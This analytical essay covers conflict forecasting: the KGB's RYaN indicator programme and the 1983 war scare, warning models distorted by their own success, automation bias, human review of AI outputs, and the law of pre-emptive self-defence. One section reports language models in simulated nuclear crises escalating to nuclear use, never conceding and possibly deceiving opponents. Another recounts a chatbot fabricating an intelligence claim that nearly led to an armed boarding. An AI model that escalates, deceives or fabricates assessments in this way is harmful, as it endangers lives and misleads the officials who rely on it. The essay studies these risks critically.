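A KGB catalogue from 1984–85 contains 292 indicators, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*. One was an unusually full car park at the White House. The historian Simon Miles lists others in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), including officials suddenly leaving a reception together, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and farmers slaughtering large numbers of livestock. KGB officers also had to watch the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

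Most of these things also happen in peacetime. If each of the 292 signs appeared by chance in 5% of fortnights, a thorough search would find about 15 of them each fortnight. A reader in Moscow who was told only about those 15, and not that the other 277 were missing, might well think war was near.

From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. This was sensible in principle, because an attack is less likely when the expected signs are absent. But according to the Advisory Board, officers in London who did not believe in the threat sent whatever they could find. Moscow praised one report, about a local campaign for blood donors, as especially interesting. Another report, about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base, came from a British newspaper, but the cable was marked as strategically important. KGB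 officers in the field did not usually name their sources, so readers in Moscow could easily have mistaken the story for secret intelligence.

The Board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which made them more worried. Two London officers told their chief that Moscow was wrong to expect an attack, and thought their own station's alarmist reports might be partly to blame. They still had good reason to keep sending them, because Moscow issued reminders about late reports and praised alarming ones.

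### How dangerous was November 1983?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. It held similar exercises every year, but this one tested new procedures and simulated moving its forces through every stage of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

The Advisory Board reports that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, saw the alert and gave instructions not to raise American readiness in response. The Board thought this was the right decision, but believed the officers in charge had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them Soviet leaders might fear an attack. If the officers had matched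 the Soviet alert, each side would have had new evidence that the other was preparing for war.

The Board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The National Security Archive, a research group that helped get the review declassified in 2015, also thinks the Soviet fear was real.

Miles thinks the danger is largely a myth. He points out that most of the evidence for a near-war comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. None of the documents Gordievsky smuggled out connects RYaN with Able Archer. Soviet-bloc intelligence had watched similar exercises in 1980 and 1981 without alarm. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. In July 1981, Andropov had told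 the head of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Several other historians, including Mark Kramer and Vojtech Mastny, agree with Miles, and he notes that those who use Eastern European archives the most are the most sceptical.

Miles makes a strong case that RYaN did not set off a crisis in November 1983. The Board describes a working model of the balance of power, while most of his evidence concerns an unfinished system for analysing signs of an attack. Both accounts could be right, and neither system would have given Moscow reason to expect an attack that month. The Board's most striking examples of distorted reports, including the blood drive and the newspaper story, date from around March 1984, so they cannot have influenced Soviet behaviour four months earlier.

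His case is weaker on what the Soviet armed forces feared. The KGB's archives have never been generally open to scholars, and Perroots saw the alert without Gordievsky's help. But armies also go on alert as a precaution, and the Board admits that American intelligence detected no large-scale preparations for war. RYaN is therefore much weaker evidence that a forecast nearly caused a nuclear war than that a demand for reports can distort a warning system. The evidence of distortion is good, even though many of the details about the London station probably come from Gordievsky too.

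The Board's advice to American analysts does not depend on who is right about 1983. In two estimates in 1984, the agencies had stated firmly that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. The Board wanted them to set out each plausible explanation of Soviet behaviour, with a rough probability and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. This is close to the cost-loss rule, with restraint as the precaution. Even if there was only a 10% chance that the Soviet fear was genuine, a less provocative exercise might have been worthwhile. American officials did keep several senior figures out of Able Archer when they planned it, to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

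### Forecasts that invite a crackdown

Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme told The Economist that forecasts of unrest, justified or not, will tempt some regimes to crack down before anything has happened. This is plausible because a list of towns where unrest is likely is as useful to secret police as to mediators. But he gave no example, so it is unclear how often this happens.

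A crackdown also makes the forecast almost impossible to judge. If the police arrest the organisers and the town stays quiet, the forecast counts as a false alarm, even though a large protest might have happened without the arrests. If the arrests instead provoke a protest by people who would otherwise have stayed at home, the forecast counts as a success.

Forecasters can publish less detail. In April 2026 the International Organization for Migration, a UN body, forecast that drought, floods and fighting would drive 304,362 people in Somalia from their homes within three months. It published the forecast in less geographical detail than it could have, which The Economist links to the risk of drawing unwelcome attention to vulnerable people. But aid workers need to know which district to send supplies to. Giving the detailed version only to them would help as long as nobody leaks it, though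 it would not stop a government that has its own model.

### An adversary who knows the indicators

Egypt's yearly exercises before the 1973 war triggered Israel's warning signs so often that they became less informative. An attacker can also hide the signs. If the neighbour keeps its blood supplies in civilian hospitals and moves its tanks under cloud, the satellite alarm might sound before only 30% of attacks instead of 90%. The probability of an attack in a month without an alarm would then rise from about 0.04% to 0.3%. That is still low, but it is seven times as high as the ministry believes and close to the 0.4% it would have assumed without a satellite.

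*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) says that a capable enemy is likely to conceal its plans and plant deceptions. It describes CADET, an older US Army planning tool that worked out how an enemy might respond to each step of a battle plan. Nine officers graded plans without knowing whether CADET or human staff had written them. On average, they gave CADET's plans 4.2 out of 10 and the staff's plans 4.4, a difference too small to be meaningful. The officers never felt that CADET paid too little attention to the enemy, although it did not account for deception. A model can therefore match human experts in a blind test and still have a weakness that a real opponent would exploit.

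Keeping the indicators secret gives some protection, but it stops outsiders from checking the model. Secrecy also failed the KGB, because Gordievsky was working for the British. A better defence is to rely on signs that are hard to fake. A general can easily set out a few dummy tanks, but faking an invasion convincingly requires moving real field hospitals and fuel, perhaps for weeks.

False signals can also be dangerous for the side that sends them. The Advisory Board quotes the FBI as saying that some American agencies had used double agents to pass the Soviets material that could suggest plans to attack first. The agencies may only have wanted to make the double agents credible. But the KGB was looking for signs of such an attack, and a Soviet analyst would have had little reason to discount information from an apparently good source.

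### A warning that works

A successful warning can damage the model that produced it. Suppose that, if nobody responded, a neighbouring country would attack in 30% of the months in which its army stocks blood near the border. A model that has learned this forecasts a 30% chance of attack in each of those months. The government reinforces the border after every warning, which deters four out of five attacks, so only 6% of the warnings are followed by an attack.

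The correct model now looks badly calibrated. Its average squared error is 0.114, while a rival model that always forecasts 6% has an error of 0.056. An agency that chooses models by their scores will switch to the rival. Because 6% is below the 7.7% threshold for reinforcing, the government then stops sending troops, and the neighbour goes back to attacking in 30% of such months. Retraining the original model on the new record would lead to the same result.

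If p is the probability of an attack when nobody responds, r the share of warnings that the government acts on, and e the share of attacks that its response prevents, the record will show a rate of

$$q=p\,(1-re)$$

In the example, a 30% risk and a response that is 80% effective give q = 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06. But a 6% risk and a response that has no effect would give the same q. If the government responds to every warning, nobody could tell from even a century of records which explanation is right.

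A warning can also provoke the attack it predicts. If a government responds to the warning by sending reinforcements, and these frighten the neighbour into attacking, the record shows an accurate warning. A score that only compares forecasts with events therefore rewards warnings that cause a crisis and penalises those that prevent one, and a model trained on such a record learns the same mistakes.

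Agencies can reduce the problem by recording what the government did after each warning. They could then study warnings that arrived too late for anyone to respond, because their outcomes reflect the original risk. Comparing warnings that ministers acted on with those they ignored would be misleading, because ministers are more likely to act when the danger is greater. Analysts can also score forecasts of earlier steps, such as whether the neighbour called up reserves before the reinforcements left their barracks. Years later, archives and former officials may reveal whether anyone had planned an attack. The Board recommended interviewing Soviet officials about the war scare for a similar reason.

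This distortion probably affects public conflict forecasts only slightly so far, because governments seldom act on them. EU delegations usually get no extra money even for countries on the EU's own warning list. The distortion should be worse in a model that a defence ministry trusts and uses every week, and it will grow as governments respond more effectively.

When no American attack came, sceptics of RYaN could conclude that the threat had never existed, while believers could conclude that Soviet readiness had deterred it. By early 1985 the KGB itself had largely stopped taking the threat of a surprise attack seriously, according to the Advisory Board, but the programme continued until 1991.

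### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can run simulated crises as often as they like, unlike the real events of 1983. In an early example, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games, in which pairs of models drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

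In each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced what they meant to do, and then chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each one a number to measure escalation. The table shows how often each model reached four of the levels.

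| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear action with a more extreme one. The opponent saw the action but was not told it was an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

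The models often recognised that a precaution could look like an attack. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and de-escalated. In another, it recognised that the two sides were in a dangerous spiral but escalated sharply, on the grounds that backing down would encourage other rivals.

Opponents' reputations misled the models, much as Egypt's exercises misled Israel. In one game, GPT-5.2 had often threatened stronger action than it took. Gemini noted this and predicted a conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned the deception.

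GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. If the deadline made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including threats to the regime's survival, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The result is still a useful warning to anyone testing a model for government use, because a model that shows restraint in one kind of crisis may not do so in another.

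The high rate of nuclear use is less informative, because the rules rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could infer this from earlier turns. An all-out strike counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn, whereas a real nuclear power would expect retaliation afterwards. It is therefore not very surprising that no model made concessions. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but a fairer test would include crises in which a concession could end the danger and leave both sides better off.

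Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. He cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared language models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario. Companies have since released newer models than those in either study, so neither study can settle how a current system would behave.

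Payne also did not test models as advisers. He had them play leaders whose personalities he described, one of them as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. An official would be more likely to ask a model what a neighbour's troop movements mean and what to do about them. Researchers could test this by giving a model two versions of the border case, one in which the neighbour moves first and one in which it moves only after the government has sent reinforcements. A good adviser should give a much lower probability of attack in the second version, and should ask what the government's own army has been doing if it has not been told.

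## What happens to human judgement when a model supplies the assessment?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report had stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from a chatbot and was false, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN story of 18 September.

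### How the false report got through

An analyst at Special Operations Command wrote the report, according to Ynetnews, which retells CNN's story in detail. The table lists each step and a check that could have caught the error.

| What happened | A check that could have caught the error |
|---|---|
| The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. | Read the manifest entry and look up the material. |
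| The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. | Open each source and see whether it supports the answer. |
| The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. | State in the report that a chatbot identified the cargo. |
| The report went out across the military. | Ask the command in Hawaii that supplied the original information to confirm the claim first. |
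| Commanders prepared a boarding party, and aircraft took off. | Ask for the evidence before planning the operation. |

Officials made the last of these checks only shortly before the planned boarding, which they then called off. The formatting step was probably a large part of the problem. Commanders trust a standard report because its format normally means that a trained person has weighed the sources, but a chatbot can produce the same format when nobody has.

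Another reason to doubt the claim was that such cargoes, like attacks across the border, are so rare that most reports of them will be false. If one ship in 10,000 carried nuclear weapons parts and a chatbot wrongly reported them on one in 1,000 of the rest, about 10 of every 11 reports would be wrong.

Much about the case is still unknown. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not specify the ship's cargo or destination, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though a former official said in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* that the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. The analyst's exact question is not public either, and the chatbot may have invented the claim or misread a real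 document. It is also unclear why officials looked at the report again, so outsiders cannot tell whether the military has a reliable check or was lucky. One source said the report "almost started a war", but China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that similar errors had happened before, but outsiders cannot work out an error rate without knowing how many AI-assisted reports were correct.

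The report was a false account of the present, but a bad forecast could reach commanders in the same way. An analyst could ask a forecasting agent for the probability of an attack, use AI to write up the answer, and send it out. The error would be harder to catch than a false claim about a ship's cargo, because nobody can check a forecast against events that haven't happened yet. False reports about the present can also distort forecasts. An agent asked whether Iran would test a nuclear weapon by December should have raised its probability estimate after reading the ship report. A commander who then saw both the report and the forecast might have mistaken one chatbot error for two independent warnings.

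### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may act on a wrong output, as the analyst did, or fail to act because the machine gave no alarm. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

American forces have relied on automated systems too much in some cases and too little in others. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) partly blames the established practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's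 combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, use such advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers said came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

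People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, but the figures include people who accepted a good correction as well as those who followed bad advice. The results for participants who had done badly in the practice rounds are more useful. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the changes were improvements, roughly what they could have expected from changing answers at random. Among those with the most, the share was nearly 70%.

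In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice 3.9% of the time, and the civilians 9%. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

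Training may explain the cadets' result, as the researchers suggest, but the study cannot show that it does. The civilians got only 52% of the practice questions right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77%, so the civilians had more reason to accept advice. The statistical adjustment reduces this problem but may not remove it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and most people learned a lot about AI's mistakes in that time.

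The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably much too high. If it were right, distrust would have been far more common than excessive trust. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, so about 520 of the easier rounds should have included it. The paper's percentages cover 516 rounds, so they seem to include those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

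Encouragingly, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, whether it was human or AI. The matched civilians hardly reacted. But the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so an agency that exaggerated its testing could mislead well-trained officers more than untrained ones.

Even experienced people can be misled by a model's wrong assessment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Their accuracy was normally about 80%, but it fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. The more experienced radiologists did better but were still misled.

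Senior officers say they are cautious about AI. In October 2023, Lushenko asked students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in AI in invented wartime situations (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.68 when humans kept some control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. It was also higher for intelligence collection than for strikes. Hughes and colleagues similarly found that British officials had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than to explain their causes. Trusting AI more for intelligence work could be a weakness, because in the case of the ship the chatbot misidentified something and the mistake nearly led to the use of force. These studies also measured attitudes, and an officer who distrusts AI in a survey may still follow it when tired and on duty.

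### When does a person improve on the model?

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people without it (g = 0.53), where the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the smaller set of comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

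An earlier analysis by the same team, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, human-AI pairs beat the human alone by 0.46 when the human was stronger, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the losses came in tasks that required a decision, and that people gained from AI when creating content. Intelligence assessments involve both, so AI may improve an analyst's writing while making her conclusions worse.

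The reason for the losses is that a reviewer can reject correct answers as well as wrong ones. Let e be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, c the share of these that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of correct answers that she spoils. Her review raises accuracy only if

$$e\,c>(1-e)\,s$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of the errors but also overrules 60 of the 900 correct answers. Her review lowers the number of correct answers from 900 to 880, even though she seems careful. She improves the results only if she is right more than half the time when she overrules the model.

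If one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, however, the goal should be to reduce harm rather than to maximise accuracy. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer from the model does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. Without the reviewer, the 100 errors cause 1,000 units of harm. With her, the remaining 60 errors cause 600 units and her own mistakes cause 60, so she reduces the harm by about a third. The decision to carry out an armed boarding of a Chinese ship has this kind of imbalance. Routine forecasts of next month's violence often don't, and a reviewer who adjusts them by instinct may well make them worse.

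Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In the border example, the model could calculate the base rate while the analyst looked for information the model could not have, such as the missing field kitchens. The finding is only a correlation across very different experiments, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers. The analysis also does not focus on forecasting or intelligence.

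Explanations from the model are a less certain remedy. People did better in studies where the AI's advice came with an explanation, but those studies may have differed in other ways. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested explanations directly by adding a language model's analysis to AI predictions about people's incomes and criminal reoffending. The analysis did not significantly change participants' accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice.

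### What time pressure does

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying sets of logical rules. Some participants saw an AI recommendation before deciding, and others only after giving a first answer. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, half of the conditions imposed time pressure. Under time pressure, participants over-relied on the AI more when they saw its recommendation first than in the other arrangements. The researchers did not find this difference without time pressure.

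The researchers attribute this to anchoring. People start from the first answer they see and adjust it as they think, and a person in a hurry stops adjusting sooner. In the smaller experiment, people who had worked under time pressure kept much the same habits once the timer was gone. If analysts react similarly, those who learn to use a tool during a crisis may scrutinise it too little afterwards. But the participants were not analysts, and their wrong answers did no real harm because the alien in the task was imaginary.

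Earlier experiments found that people rely less on wrong advice if they reach their own answer before seeing the advice. This takes longer, though, and experts who have already put effort into their own answer may pay too little attention to good advice. An agency could reserve this approach for questions where a wrong answer would do great harm.

Chatbots may add to the problem because they write fluently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make AI advice seem more credible, and that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot on their minds. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot made users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. The effect was similar to showing people only evidence for what they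 already believed. An analyst who suspects a ship and asks a chatbot about it could easily become more certain without good reason.

### What a reviewer needs

A human reviewer can approve a model's output with no realistic chance of noticing that it is wrong. To check the ship report properly, a reviewer would have needed to see the manifest entry beside the claim about it. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that finished reports usually leave out the alternative explanations analysts considered and the source biases they weighed. Because language models sometimes cite documents that do not exist, the reviewer also needs to be able to open each source, not just see it listed. For a forecast, she needs the base rate, the main pieces of evidence, and how much each one changed the probability.

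Reviewers also need time. If AI lets a team produce 80 reports a day instead of 10, a reviewer with eight hours has six minutes for each instead of 48. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes analysts who receive a machine's findings in seconds but wait hours or days for others to validate the sources and approve the report. The article treats this mainly as a sign that procedures need modernising. Some of the delay is probably bureaucracy, but some is necessary checking. According to the same article, some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

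The way agencies ask people to review a model's assessment may also affect how well they catch its errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think harder about an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. Participants who had to examine the plan's assumptions were the most accurate at judging whether the AI's work contained errors. Those who had to consider "what if" questions were less accurate than people who got no prompt.

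A second reviewer helps only if she works independently. If two people each independently miss 40% of errors, 16% get past both. If the second person sees the first one's approval and agrees, 40% still get through. The second reviewer should therefore start from the original evidence, before seeing the model's answer or her colleague's opinion. Asking the same chatbot again is a poor substitute because it may repeat its mistake.

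Reviewers must also be able to refuse. Whoever stopped the boarding had that authority, or could persuade somebody who did, even with aircraft in the air. Refusing will be harder for a junior analyst whose superiors want faster reports. The KGB's officers in London faced similar pressure because headquarters rewarded reports and not doubts. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts might trust it too readily. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to remove barriers to AI and make it available to about three million staff. Officials also said there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations.

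Reviewers need a record of how often the model has been right on this kind of question. A good score on general forecasting does not show that a system can identify cargo, for example. The record should include the model's version, the exact question, its answer, the reviewer's own first judgement and the outcome. An agency could then check whether its reviewers were right more than half the time when they overruled the model. Hughes and colleagues recommend a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence, but accreditation cannot show how a particular team uses a system.

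Better models will not necessarily make review easier. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If one report in 100 contains a serious error, a reviewer who checks ten a week will see one about every ten weeks. An agency could keep reviewers alert and measure how many errors they catch by adding a few reports with deliberate mistakes, then removing them before anyone can act on them.

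### The case against more checking

People make serious mistakes without AI too. Israel's analysts misread Egypt's preparations in 1973, and before the 2003 invasion American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* says the Iraq failure helped persuade the agencies to adopt common standards for analysis, but warns that such standards can become a bureaucratic exercise. Hughes and colleagues add that refusing to use AI is also risky, because analysts may miss patterns when there is more material than they can read. A fair test would compare reports written with AI and without it, including the warnings each method missed. Nobody appears to have published such a test for intelligence work.

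Checking also uses up lead time, but the border example shows that the delay might be worth accepting. The satellite alarm sounded before 36 attacks but also in 498 quiet months, so reinforcing the border after every alarm would have cost more than it saved.

Suppose a review rejects half of the false alarms and none of the genuine ones. The government would reinforce 285 times, at a cost of about €142 billion, and could still avert €234 billion in losses if the troops always arrived in time. The review would be worthwhile as long as it made fewer than about 39% of the genuine warnings too late to use. If troops need several days to move, a review that takes an hour would easily stay below that limit, but one that takes a week might not. For a missile already in flight, even a few minutes could be too long.

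Officials can avoid much of the delay by taking reversible steps while somebody checks the report. Sending aircraft to watch the Chinese ship would have kept a boarding possible without committing anyone to it. Somebody needed to check the analyst's sources before armed personnel went aboard, and there would normally be enough time for that while the ship was at sea.

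## What do law and policy require of people who act on model outputs?

A government may act on a forecast by watching a foreign ship or reinforcing its own side of a border, since neither step normally breaks international law. Attacking another country does break it, unless one of a few exceptions applies. The cost-loss rule might favour a first strike even when the probability of attack is fairly low, but the legality of a strike depends on different criteria.

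### When may a state strike first?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, but the Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter does not mention attacks that have yet to begin. Self-defence must also be necessary, meaning that nothing short of force would protect the country, and proportionate to the aim of stopping the attack.

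For attacks that have not yet happened, lawyers usually start with the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers derive the test of imminence from this, although Webster did not use the word. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, points out that Webster was describing the need to act, not the coming attack. The British may also have been responding to an attack that was already under way, which would make the case a poor precedent for acting on forecasts.

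On the narrow reading, a state may act before it is attacked only in an extreme case, if at all. Roscini (2026) argues in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. Many scholars accept a limited right of this kind. O'Meara lists about a dozen states that have recently claimed or recognised one, including Japan, Iran and Israel. Others reject it, and the International Court of Justice has twice declined to rule on the question.

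The broad reading comes from the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem. The American, British and Australian governments have adopted his five factors: the nature and immediacy of the threat, the probability of an attack, whether it would be part of a continuing pattern of attacks, how much damage it would do, and whether there will be a later chance to stop it with less harm to others. Bethlehem was writing about terrorist groups, and it is unclear whether his factors also apply between states or how much weight each should have.

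A British drone strike in August 2015 shows why the difference matters. It killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State in Syria. The government said he was planning and directing "imminent armed attacks". Under the narrow reading, it would have had to show that a particular attack was about to happen, whereas under the broad one it could also argue that it might not find Khan again before he attacked.

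If a government multiplied two of Bethlehem's factors, the probability of an attack and the damage it would do, it would be applying the cost-loss rule again, and a terrible enough weapon would justify a strike at almost any probability. O'Meara defends a flexible test but rules this out. He requires that the attack be positively identified and that force be the only reasonable means left at that moment. Under his test, a state may not use force against a threat that is still only a possibility, however grave it is. This is better than weighing factors because it obliges ministers to ask whether anything else could still work.

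The US government went further in 2002, when it claimed a right to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Most conflict forecasts leave the same uncertainty. O'Meara calls the claimed right preventive self-defence and reports that nearly all scholars reject it, as do Britain and the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than half the world's states.

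### Why a high probability is not enough

A high probability of attack over a long period is not evidence that an attack is imminent. Suppose a model estimates a 5% chance each month that a neighbouring state will attack. Over five years, the chance of at least one attack is 95%. An official could truthfully tell ministers that an attack was almost certain, yet the next month would still most likely be peaceful, and the government would have time to negotiate, fortify the border or find allies.

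An attack can also be imminent without being certain. After two independent alarms, the probability of an attack this month was 57%. A third alarm would raise it to about 96%, so a government that struck first whenever all three sounded would, in about one case in 25, hit a country that was not about to attack. In the other 24, it would still have to show that reinforcements or an urgent diplomatic warning could not have prevented the attack.

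Some lawyers have suggested that if an AI system concludes from a ruler's personality, record and weapons that he will eventually attack a neighbouring state, that state might be allowed to remove him first, which could spare many civilians. Roscini replies that this treats a probability as a certainty, and that even a certain attack would not justify force while there was time to avert it peacefully. The main aim of anticipatory intelligence is a longer lead time, which weakens the legal case for using force.

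Roscini also doubts that there is enough data. American courts already use software to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and he imagines a similar tool for judging whether a state that has stopped attacking will resume. But courts deal with many defendants, while there have been few armed attacks between states since 1945, and their circumstances differed greatly. An adversary could also fake evidence, for example by routing a cyber attack through a third country's computers so that the victim retaliates against the wrong state.

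A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council, and Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, stresses that the state must justify doing so. Engelsberg Ideas' *The rights and wrongs of self-defence* describes the difficulty of proving something that has not happened yet. The International Law Association, a body of legal experts, has suggested requiring "objectively verifiable indicators" of a specific attack. At the border, these might be intercepted orders naming a date, and fuel and field hospitals moving up behind named units. The government would also have to explain why other measures would fail, although it need not have tried them all.

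A model could help to find and date those signs. But Roscini thinks it would arguably not be enough for a system to report a 90% chance of attack, and that it would at least have to give the grounds for its conclusion. Agencies may be reluctant to publish grounds that come from secret sources, but other states can't check a percentage without them.

The law on honest mistakes is less clear. The International Court of Justice has called the necessity requirement "strict and objective", which seems to leave little room for a state that attacked in good faith because its model was wrong. Roscini also notes that states must use all the information reasonably available to them, so AI could raise the standard of care. If the defence ministry's own software had put the risk of an attack at 6.7%, ministers would struggle to explain why they had treated it as certain.

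### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the American ambassador, Michael Waltz, wrote that any analysis of the threat's imminence must take into account Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct". He described attacks since 1979 and a recent expansion of missile production, but did not identify a specific attack that Iran was about to launch.

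Past violence is often the best predictor of future violence, so Waltz's argument would be a reasonable start to a forecast. But it is weak evidence that an attack is imminent, because a 47-year record gives little reason to expect one in any particular week. The American government took a stricter view of such arguments in 1981, when it joined the rest of the Security Council in condemning Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and said that a state's military capacity to do harm was not a sufficient reason to attack it.

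In April, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, argued instead that the United States and Israel had already been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* points out that he did not rely on an imminent threat. It objects that President Trump had declared the earlier war over, and that negotiators were due to meet again the week after the attack. The second objection is especially strong because further talks were an obvious alternative to force.

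The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *The February 28 Joint Kinetic Operation* (2026), an advocacy paper, defends the strikes as lawful pre-emptive self-defence. Iran's ambassador told the UN that they met none of the criteria, according to L'Orient Today's *At the UN, Tehran condemns strikes on Iran*. The Security Council is unlikely to settle the dispute, since the United States can veto any resolution against itself. A government with a veto may therefore worry more about its allies and its own legislature than about a legal ruling.

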